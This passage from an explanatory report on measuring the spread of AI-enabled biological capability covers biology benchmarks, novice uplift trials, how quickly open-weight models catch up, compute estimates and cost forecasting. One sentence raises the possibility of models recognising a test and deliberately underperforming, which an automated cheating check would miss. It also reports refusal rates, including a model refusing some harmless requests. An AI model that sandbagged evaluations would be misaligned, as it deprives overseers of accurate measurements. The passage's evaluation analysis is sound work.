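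Access to a laboratory also does not guarantee the ability to use it well. Brockmann and colleagues note that customers still need practical experience to define an experiment and anticipate what may go wrong, and that cloud laboratories do not offer every technique. If Velmark's researchers needed 1,600 attempts to get 400 successful experiments, while other customers needed only 700 attempts to get 600, Velmark's researchers probably still have a lot to learn.

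## Testing what AI systems can do in biology

Trackers can measure an AI model's capability directly, without relying on papers, purchases or laboratories, by giving it biological problems and scoring its work. The results can also arrive early. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an American non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, SecureBio got access to OpenAI's new model on October 26, 2026. It delivered its first findings four days later, more than two weeks before the public could use the model.

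| Design | Who or what takes the test | Comparison group | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question set | An AI model answering written questions | Experts answering the same questions | Share correct |
| Agent task | An AI model that can run software and analyse data | Experts or a published result | Share of tasks solved |
| Controlled trial | People with AI help | Similar people without it | Success rate in each group |

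*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of test, the refusal test, which measures whether a model will answer dangerous questions rather than whether it can.

### Question sets and SecureBio's dashboard

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the three public tests that AI companies use most often to assess biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that the test's makers worked with 57 expert virologists to write 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. The makers tried to choose questions whose answers are not on the internet.

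*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists who could search the web averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions.

A virologist who knows the field can still score 22%, because many of SecureBio's questions give credit only for selecting every correct answer. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74^5, or 22%. To score 61%, a model would have to judge each statement correctly about 90.5% of the time.

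SecureBio publishes its scores for AI models on a dashboard that covers more than three years, nine AI companies and over a dozen measures. SecureBio runs every model with the same settings, so its scores are easier to compare than the ones AI companies publish themselves. The dashboard also combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index.

Scores have risen a lot. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled. On the full test, the top score has since risen from 43.8% (o3) to about 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026). Measured against SecureBio's current expert baseline of 21.6%, the top score has gone from twice the experts' score to almost three times.

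The latest gains are smaller and less consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on VCT than GPT-6 Astra, a difference of only about ten questions. It also improved slightly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

SecureBio has also written a version of VCT that is harder to answer through shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on this version too. If it had relied heavily on shortcuts in the original, its score should have dropped, unless the new questions are easier in other ways.

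Refusals complicate all these comparisons. In an earlier assessment, SecureBio found that some models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 60% if refusals are left out and 36% if they count as errors. SecureBio leaves them out because it wants to know what the model can do. Its figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a version with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary users would get less help. Leaving out refusals can also overstate a model's ability if it refuses mainly the hardest questions.

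### Tasks for AI agents

Question sets do not show whether a model can carry out a long piece of work. In BioMysteryBench, a test from the AI company Anthropic, an agent receives real biological data without labels, such as where a sample came from, and has to recover the missing information by running software, writing code and searching databases. *BioMysteryBench* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that compares AI models, gives results for 30 models as of November 5.

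Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 81.1%, and four other models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 79% and 80%. The published error counts imply that the test has 90 tasks and that each model tried every task three times. First and fifth place therefore differ by only five of 270 attempts, which is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

Up to five experts tried each task, and Anthropic recorded whether any of them solved it. This helps identify tasks that are hard for people, but it does not give an average expert score to compare with the 81%.

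In one of SecureBio's tests, an agent receives published papers about a biological AI model and has to build a working copy. On these tasks, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance. If agents can do this reliably, others will soon be able to reproduce a model whose developer publishes a detailed paper but withholds the weights. Rebuilding a very large model would still take data and computing power that many groups lack.

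Newer tests try to get closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in scientific papers leave out much of the ambiguity that scientists face. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another OpenAI test, in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics, so it cannot have seen the answers in training. But with 21 results, a model that got 70% right could easily have a true accuracy between about 50% and 90%.

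### Trials with novices

Controlled trials measure what people can do with AI, which is closer to what biosecurity officials want to know. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did biology tasks on a computer, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI. The study describes the AI group as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, and the group's accuracy was about 3.5 times as high.

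On VCT, the novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without it. The score with AI was above the experts' average but well below what o3 scored alone, so novices may fail to elicit a model's best answers or to recognise when its answers are correct.

The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks, such as growing cells, that together represent a longer virology procedure. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

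Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Because only nine people succeeded in total, the confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter as many completions with AI to 2.6 times as many. If AI had doubled the completion rate to 13%, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed it.

The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' confidence in the models fell during the study.

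In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested some readers' conclusion that novices mainly lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. They read the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task. The original analysis recorded that 56 people had requested the right materials and that only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 people used suitable materials and a suitable method, so their success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%.

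The AI models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial may therefore show a larger effect. The 41% figure is probably too high for novices in general, though, because the people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

The trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, when the models it used were already out of date. Marshall and colleagues note that such studies are also expensive and ethically constrained, so they cannot replace faster tests. AI companies have to decide on safeguards without such studies. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

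Published laboratory trials with experienced scientists are hard to find. This seriously limits comparisons between countries, because a national programme would employ trained staff rather than novices.

### How long open models take to catch up

Test scores can also show how fast a capability spreads. Companies can monitor and restrict the users of a closed model, but users of an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one is therefore a useful measure of diffusion. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple rule:

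lag = release date of the open model − earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high

On an index of general ability, for example, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, 3.4 months after the closed model GPT-5.4 reached that level. By then, the best closed model scored 60. The lag measures how long only closed models had a given level of ability, and it can be short even when the best closed models are far ahead.

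Vals AI's scores allow a rough estimate of how long downloadable models take to match proprietary ones in biology. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, solved 60.0% of the tasks in BioMysteryBench, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 72.6%. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On that schedule, people could download a model at least as good as Google's on this benchmark about five months after Google's release.

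This estimate could be too high or too low, because Vals AI's list contains few older models. Another open-weight model seems quite likely to have passed 60% before July, given how far Kimi K3 exceeded that score. Another closed model may also have passed 60% before February. No open-weight model on the list had reached the leaders' 79% by November 5.

VCT is harder to use for this purpose. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 50.5% for Kimi K3 and about 52% for Beam, the American company's own open-weight model. Both scores cover only the text questions, while SecureBio's 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra includes questions with images. The nine-point difference between Beam and GPT-6.2 Astra therefore reflects both the different questions and any difference in ability.

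Most other estimates of the lag concern general ability or cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity. The five-month estimate for biology falls within this range. If it is about right, restricting access to a closed model gives governments less than half a year to prepare for a similar open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

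The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared Meta's new open-weight model with other open-weight models from the US and China on public and private biology tests. Meta's model generally did no better than the others, so releasing it probably added little to the help with biology that people could already get from models they can download.

### Comparing American and Chinese models

BioMysteryBench gives one of the broadest recent comparisons of models from different countries on biological work:

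| Model | Developer's country | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | United States | 81.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 76.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 75.6% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 67.8% |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | France | 67.0% |
| Beam 1.0 | United States | 42.6% |

In Vals AI's testing, the best Chinese model scores less than six points below the best American one. The gap in ability may be larger, because Vals AI counts refusals as failures and the leading American companies heavily restrict their models' answers to biological questions.

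Rankings also change with the test. Beam was slightly ahead of Kimi K3 on VCT's text questions but is 30 points behind it here. Refusals may explain part of the difference, since Beam complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests in Reflection AI's own safety tests. Analysing data with software is also a different skill from answering questions.

Government tests offer a check on developers' own claims. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model roughly matched American models released two months earlier on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. But CAISI (2026) found the model comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on a set of tests that CAISI had fixed in advance.

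CAISI combines its tests with item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Because the method also estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that were not all given the same tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

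The gap in science was much smaller. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek's model scored 74%, compared with 72% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. China may be closer in science than in software, or the model may have scored well because it was trained on the same or similar questions. CAISI's science tests offered less protection against such training than its two held-out tests, which covered programming and abstract reasoning and used questions that developers could not easily train on.

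Practice on public tests probably affects scores a good deal. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. If biology follows the same pattern, the five-month estimate from BioMysteryBench, whose task materials are public, may be too short.

CAISI's evaluation does not report a separate biology score, and its joint test of Kimi K3 with the British institute covered only cybersecurity. Think-tank estimates are rougher. The Center for a New American Security puts Chinese AI three to twelve months behind overall, and reports that DeepSeek-R1, an older open-weight model, scored 38.6% on VCT, well above the human average. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that Concordia AI, in China, runs a platform that monitors 15 developers from several countries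 for risks, including biological ones. Comparing its results with SecureBio's for the same models would show how much the results depend on the evaluator.

### Ceilings and missing tests

A test stops being useful for tracking when the best models can solve nearly all of it. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information about the newest models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks, and an average over all tasks hides this. Suppose that 70 of 100 tasks are easy for every model and 10 have faulty answer keys, so a model that answers every task correctly scores 90%. A rise from 80% to 90% then means going from solving half of the remaining 20 tasks to solving all of them.

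Ceilings also distort estimates of the lag. Suppose closed models reach a test's ceiling in January and keep improving. In June, an open-weight model reaches the same score, but its real ability matches that of the closed models of April, so the true lag is two months. The gap in points is zero, which makes the open model appear to have caught up. The rule above gives a lag of five months, because a closed model first had that score in January.

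Scores can also be too low if models recognise a test and hold back, or too high if they exploit loopholes. Vals AI had its automated judge look for cheating and reports that it found none, but this check would not reveal a model that was holding back.

Evaluators can test only the models that companies give them. Even SecureBio's early access began just three weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and OpenAI had a stronger internal model by late November. Companies may therefore reach a given score months before the public record shows it, so estimates based on release dates understate the lag.

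Tests cover specialised biological tools least well. Evaluators can put VCT's questions to a chatbot from any country but not to a model that predicts protein structures, and a genome model needs a third kind of test. IQuest Lab's *UBio ARCK* describes the testing of life-science AI as fragmented, with no common framework for interpreting the results. It tries to provide a framework by sorting tests into general ability, research assistance and biological design.

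Such a framework helps readers find comparable results, but someone still has to run the same test on many tools. For protein design, an evaluator could run the existing MotifBench test on each major tool at release, then make and test a sample of the designs in one laboratory. If the evaluator also recorded each tool's release date and country, the results would show how long it takes others to match the best protein-design tools. Neither the lists of models nor the chatbot tests can show this.

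## Projecting trends forward

Test scores, purchase records and counts of papers describe the present or the recent past. To estimate when other countries or companies will catch up, analysts often extend past trends. This can be fairly accurate for a few years, but a single new kind of machine can make a forecast wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. Suppose Velmark's automated laboratories run 100,000 experiments in the first year, 200,000 in the second and 400,000 in the third. On an ordinary chart, these numbers form a curve that keeps getting steeper. Their base-10 logarithms are about 5.0, 5.3 and 5.6, which lie on a straight line. Extending the line by five years gives 7.1, or about 13 million experiments a year.

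A small error in the estimated growth rate compounds. If Velmark's output grows by 80% a year from then on instead of doubling, it will reach only 7.6 million experiments, about 40% fewer than the forecast.

### Estimating training compute

AI analysts most often extrapolate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Many developers of biological models do not report it, so Epoch AI estimates it from other details in their papers. Epoch AI illustrates its two main estimation methods with DNABERT, a 2021 model of DNA sequences.

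The first method starts from the hardware. DNABERT's developers trained it for about 25 days on eight Nvidia chips. Epoch AI took each chip's top speed as 2.7 × 10^13 operations per second and assumed that training used 30% of it:

25 days × 86,400 seconds × 8 chips × 2.7 × 10^13 × 0.3 = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

The second method counts the operations. For models of this type, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each unit of data. DNABERT has 110 million parameters, and its training took 120,000 steps, each with 2,000 sequences of up to 512 units:

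6 × 110 million × 120,000 × 2,000 × 512 = 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP

Epoch AI combined the results by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is 1.07 × 10^20.

The two results differ by a factor of only 1.7, which is reassuring because they rely on different information. They would match if the chips ran at 17% of their top speed instead of 30%. Comparing the methods can also expose mistakes. Another field in Epoch AI's documentation lists DNABERT as having 16 million parameters instead of 110 million. With that number, the second method would give 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a tenth of the first result, so the 16 million figure is probably an error.

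Epoch AI labels each estimate by how far off it could be, with 90% confidence:

- "Confident" estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value.
- "Likely" estimates are within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" estimates are within a factor of 31.

DNABERT's estimate is rated "confident", so the true value is probably between 3.6 × 10^19 and 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A speculative estimate has an almost thousandfold range. Random errors partly cancel when an analyst fits a line through many models. If Epoch AI's assumption of 30% is too high for every model, its hardware estimates will all be too high, but the growth rate will still be right.

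### Fast growth, then a slowdown

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, an early analysis, found that the compute used to train biological sequence models grew 8 to 10 times a year over six years. The largest model was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in the first half of 2023. That was six times the threshold above which an October 2023 White House order, since revoked, required developers of biological models to report to the government.

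With more models in the database, Villalobos and Atanasov found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and then a slowdown. Epoch AI examined the slowdown separately for protein language models, which learn patterns in sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and for specialised models such as AlphaFold. It kept only models that were among the four largest of their kind when released, then looked for the month where a bend in the trend line best fitted the data.

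| Type of model | Date of the bend | Growth per year since then | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein language models | May 2021 | 3.7 times | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Specialised models | May 2022 | 2.2 times | 1.1 to 7.4 |

These trends are based on only 18 protein language models and 17 specialised ones. Using the ten largest models instead of the four largest changes the growth rates to 2.7 and 4.3, which reverses their order. The range for specialised models then runs from 0.3 to 22, so compute could be shrinking by two-thirds a year or growing faster than ever. Epoch AI thinks the slowdown is real because it is unlikely to have missed very large models, which tend to attract attention. That seems right, but the data give little indication of how large the slowdown was.

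A forecaster in mid-2023 could have started from xTrimoPGLM-100B and projected the training compute of the largest biological model of early 2026. Growth of 9 times a year gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and growth of 3.7 times a year gives 1.6 × 10^25. In its 2026 report, Epoch AI found biological models trained with up to about 10^24 FLOP, so the first projection is about 150 times too high and the second about 16 times too high.

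Part of the error comes from starting with a record-breaking model, which is usually above the trend. But both projections would be too high even from a starting point of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only a small share of recent models and knows little about models that companies keep in-house, so a larger model may exist.

### Why data may matter more

Epoch AI now puts less emphasis on compute when it studies biological models, partly because their designs vary so much that compute is hard to estimate. More importantly, it believes that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does.

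According to Epoch AI's figures for 2022–2023, the number of DNA sequences in GenBank, a large public database, grew by 31%, and the number of proteins in MGnify, which collects sequences from environmental samples, grew by 20%. The Protein Data Bank, which holds experimentally measured protein structures, grew by only 6.5%. At that rate it takes 11 years to double, while compute growing 3.7-fold a year doubles in about six months.

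Protein sequences are plentiful. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion of them, roughly ten times as many as the leading models had used. The main shortage is of measurements that show a protein's structure or function. AI models have predicted the structures of nearly a billion proteins, compared with 213,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, but a model trained on predictions may learn their mistakes.

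Epoch AI's conclusion rests on judgement rather than an experiment, and some developers are still finding large gains in public data, as Corso reported for the Boltz team. If Epoch AI is right, forecasters should pay more attention to how fast laboratories produce measurements. A country with modest computing power but many productive automated laboratories could then advance faster than forecasters would expect from compute trends.

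### Overestimates of company compute

For general-purpose models, the main difficulty is secrecy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

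IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so compute estimates for other companies may be less inflated. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figures include reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A commenter replied that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

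Overestimates of compute can distort forecasts of how many models will pass a regulatory threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, by the end of 2028. If compute grows fourfold a year and outsiders overestimate it by a factor of two, such a forecast will have models passing the threshold six months too early.

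The second error concerns diffusion and goes in the opposite direction. Suppose a model with some biological ability took 10^26 FLOP to train, but analysts believe it took 5 × 10^26. They may conclude that a Velmark company with 10^26 FLOP available is years away from matching it, when the company already has enough compute and lacks only the algorithms, which it may learn from papers or new employees.

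### The cost of reading and writing DNA

The best-known trend lines in biotechnology are the "Carlson curves", named after the analyst Rob Carlson. In 2003, he charted improvements in the machines that read DNA (sequencing) and write it (synthesis), and compared them with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The standard data on sequencing costs come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which tracked costs at the centres it funded. The last column of the table below shows the cost a forecaster would have predicted by extending the trend between the two previous dates.

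| Date | Cost per human genome | Average fall per year since the previous date | Forecast from the earlier trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | $95 million | | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% | |
| October 2015 | $1,250 | 66% | $240,000 |
| May 2022 | $525 | 12% | $1 |

The first forecast is about 190 times too high, and the second is about 500 times too low. The trend changed in early 2008, when the centres replaced an older method with machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. Costs fell extremely fast for a few years and then levelled off. Weak competition may partly explain the levelling off, because one company, Illumina, dominated the market.

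Competition has since increased. Ultima Genomics, an American company, advertised a $100 genome in 2022 and an $80 genome in 2025. The institute's figures include labour and the cost of the machines, so these prices are not directly comparable with them.

DNA sequencing became about 180,000 times cheaper between 2001 and 2022, while DNA synthesis became perhaps a hundred times cheaper. Made-to-order genes cost several dollars per DNA letter in the early 2000s and around 10 cents by the late 2010s, and the price has fallen much more slowly since. Forecasts of who will be able to build and test new genes should therefore use synthesis prices, even though the sequencing data are better.

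### How wrong a forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Unlike measurement errors, these shocks have a lasting effect, so if a new machine halves the cost this year, next year's change starts from the lower cost.

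The variance of the forecast error, measured in natural logarithms, is then roughly

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the past data. The τ is there because a new shock arrives every year. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster has to estimate the average rate of change from limited data, and an error in that rate does more damage the further ahead the forecast goes.

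Suppose a forecaster has seven years of data, and therefore six yearly changes, wants to look five years ahead, and finds that σ is 0.3. The variance is

0.3² × (5 + 25/6) = 0.825

The square root of this variance gives a standard deviation of 0.91, and e^0.91 is about 2.5. The real cost therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.5 of the forecast, or between $40 and $250 if the forecast is $100. Shocks contribute slightly more than half of the variance, and the uncertain growth rate contributes the rest. For forecasts more than six years ahead, the growth rate would contribute more than the shocks.

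Even this range is too narrow. σ is uncertain because it is estimated from only six yearly changes, so Farmer and Lafond's full formula multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.67 in this example. Their tests on real technologies also found squared errors about twice as large as the full formula predicts. With both corrections, one standard deviation becomes a factor of about 5, so the $100 forecast has a range of about $20 to $500.

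### Tests on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on cost data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each possible starting year, they predicted later costs using only the six years of data up to that point (five yearly changes). This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

Errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but they were larger than it predicts. The main reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Allowing for this made the predicted errors closely match the real ones. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism. Further ahead, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

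Errors shrank as the researchers increased the data from 4 yearly changes to 16, so forecasters should generally use the longest record they have. That advice fails when a trend really has changed. In 2015, for example, a forecaster using the full record of sequencing costs since 2001 would have expected costs to fall far faster than they did.

The tests probably make the method look a little more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They made that choice using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Technologies that failed early are also less likely to have a cost record.

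Fast-improving technologies are less predictable, which makes biotechnology harder to forecast. DNA sequencing, with 13 years of data, improved fastest of the 53 technologies and also had by far the largest shocks (σ = 0.83). The central five-year forecast based on those 13 years is that costs fall 67-fold. Under the simple formula, one standard deviation is a factor of about 9, so a fall of only 7-fold or as much as 600-fold would not be very surprising.

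A forecaster in 2007 would not have known that σ was so high, because sequencing costs had been falling fairly smoothly. If the data up to then had given a σ of 0.2, one standard deviation for an eight-year forecast would have been a factor of 2.4, while the actual error was a factor of 190. The formula can only account for shocks like those already in the data, which excludes the first big break in a trend.

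Forecasters sometimes use Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production instead of time, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it predicts costs only slightly better than a simple time trend. The two methods also usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

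### The falling price of AI

AI is getting cheaper even faster than DNA sequencing did. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which a model could reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The price fell by 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

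Roodman and Bye say the price of AI is falling four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing did. They seem to be comparing the slopes of the lines on a logarithmic scale, which would mean that the price of AI falls by the same percentage in three months as the price of sequencing fell in a year.

Other studies give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. Part of the variation comes from how long ago models first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

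This slowdown makes the average rate misleading for older abilities. Suppose models first reached a certain score two years ago, and running them on a set of tasks now costs $100. If the price falls 13-fold a year, it will be 59 cents in two years. If it falls 4.7-fold a year, it will be about $4.50. Almost any laboratory could afford either price, but the difference matters to someone who plans to run a million such sets.

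Because prices are falling, high cost limits the spread of an AI ability only briefly. If open-weight models take about five months to match closed ones in biology, the price of a given ability falls almost threefold in that time at the average rate of decline. A government's assumption that only rich organisations can afford an AI model's help with biology may hold for only about a year.

Cheaper AI does not make laboratory work cheaper to the same extent. Suppose a protein-design project in Velmark spends $20,000 on AI and $80,000 on making and testing the designs. If the AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $100,000 to about $81,500, a saving of less than a fifth. Making the AI free would then save less than 2% more. AI could also reduce the laboratory bill by proposing designs that work more often, but the trend in AI prices does not measure that effect.

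None of the five benchmarks is specifically about biology. The trend also covers prices, not what it costs companies to run the models, and companies may sell below cost to attract customers and raise prices later. That is less of a concern for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers.

### Adoption curves and hidden ceilings

Costs can keep falling for decades, but the number of users of a technology cannot exceed the number of people or laboratories with a reason to use it. Adoption therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as users learn from each other, and levels off as the remaining non-users become scarce. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

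users = ceiling / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half of the ceiling.

Suppose 10 laboratories use a new AI-driven robot system and the number is doubling every year. The table shows what happens if the system eventually suits 1,000 laboratories or 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Doubling forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
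| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 75 | 79 | 80 |
| 4 | 139 | 158 | 160 |
| 6 | 393 | 602 | 640 |
| 8 | 721 | 2,040 | 2,560 |
| 10 | 912 | 5,062 | 10,240 |

After three years, the two ceilings give counts of 75 and 79, but by year 10 the counts differ by a factor of 5.6. No inventory of automated laboratories is accurate enough to distinguish 75 from 79, since counting sites instead of members almost doubles the number of American biofoundries in the Global Biofoundry Alliance. A better statistical method cannot solve this problem, because early in the curve a tenfold higher ceiling with a midpoint about three years later produces nearly identical numbers.

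The ceiling of an S-curve becomes visible only when growth slows noticeably, and the slowdown may have another cause. Counts for recent years are often low because databases have not yet indexed all the papers. If an index is still missing 30% of last year's papers, a field whose output doubled will appear to have grown by only 40%. An analyst who fits an S-curve to these counts will probably find a ceiling that doesn't exist.

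Forecasters can get a better estimate of the ceiling from other sources, such as a count of the laboratories that do the kind of work the system automates. They should also allow for the ceiling to move. If the price halves, many laboratories that could not justify buying the system may do so.

Biologists' use of large language models shows how hard it is to project a trend forward. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists now acknowledge using these models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Language models should have far more potential users, because specialised tools are useful only for certain kinds of research, while nearly every biologist writes papers and many write code. But acknowledgements also depend on whether researchers think they have to disclose their use. Most biologists could already be using language models,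 in which case a further rise in acknowledgements would mainly show that more of them are disclosing it.

### Predicting which research areas will grow

Analysts can also forecast growth in research itself. CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters based on how they cite each other, includes predictions of which clusters will grow unusually fast. Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and CSET's Dewey Murdick tested the underlying method in a 2020 study in *PLOS ONE*. They combined several indicators into one score, used it to predict which clusters would grow exceptionally over the next three years, and checked hundreds of thousands of forecasts against what happened.

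The method beat the targets of an earlier US intelligence research programme in six of nine major fields of science. It did especially well in computing, where 10 of 11 disciplines met the targets. Since it fell short in three fields, analysts should check its record in the relevant part of biology before relying on it.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to score these forecasts because exceptional growth is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clusters will grow exceptionally, and a forecaster names 50 clusters and gets 20 right. With 30 misses and 30 false alarms, 940 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, an accuracy of 94%. Predicting that no cluster would grow exceptionally would score 95%.

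Weather forecasters, who have the same problem with tornadoes, often use the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

The forecaster in the example scores 20/80, or 25%, and the person who predicted nothing scores zero. Naming 50 clusters at random would score about 3%, so the forecaster does much better than chance, although more than half of the warnings are false. Forecasts this accurate are good enough for deciding which research areas an expert should read about first, but too unreliable for deciding which ones to restrict or fund.

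A harder test would be to compare the forecasts with the simple rule of picking the clusters that grew fastest last year. This rule may do quite well, because research areas often keep growing for several years as new students and grants arrive. Even a correct forecast covers only the number of papers, which can grow without the technology improving.

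## Expert forecasts and horizon scans

Trend lines can only reflect what has already shown up in the data. An expert may also know about a result that nobody has published yet, or a new machine that only a few laboratories are testing. Analysts collect such knowledge in three main ways:

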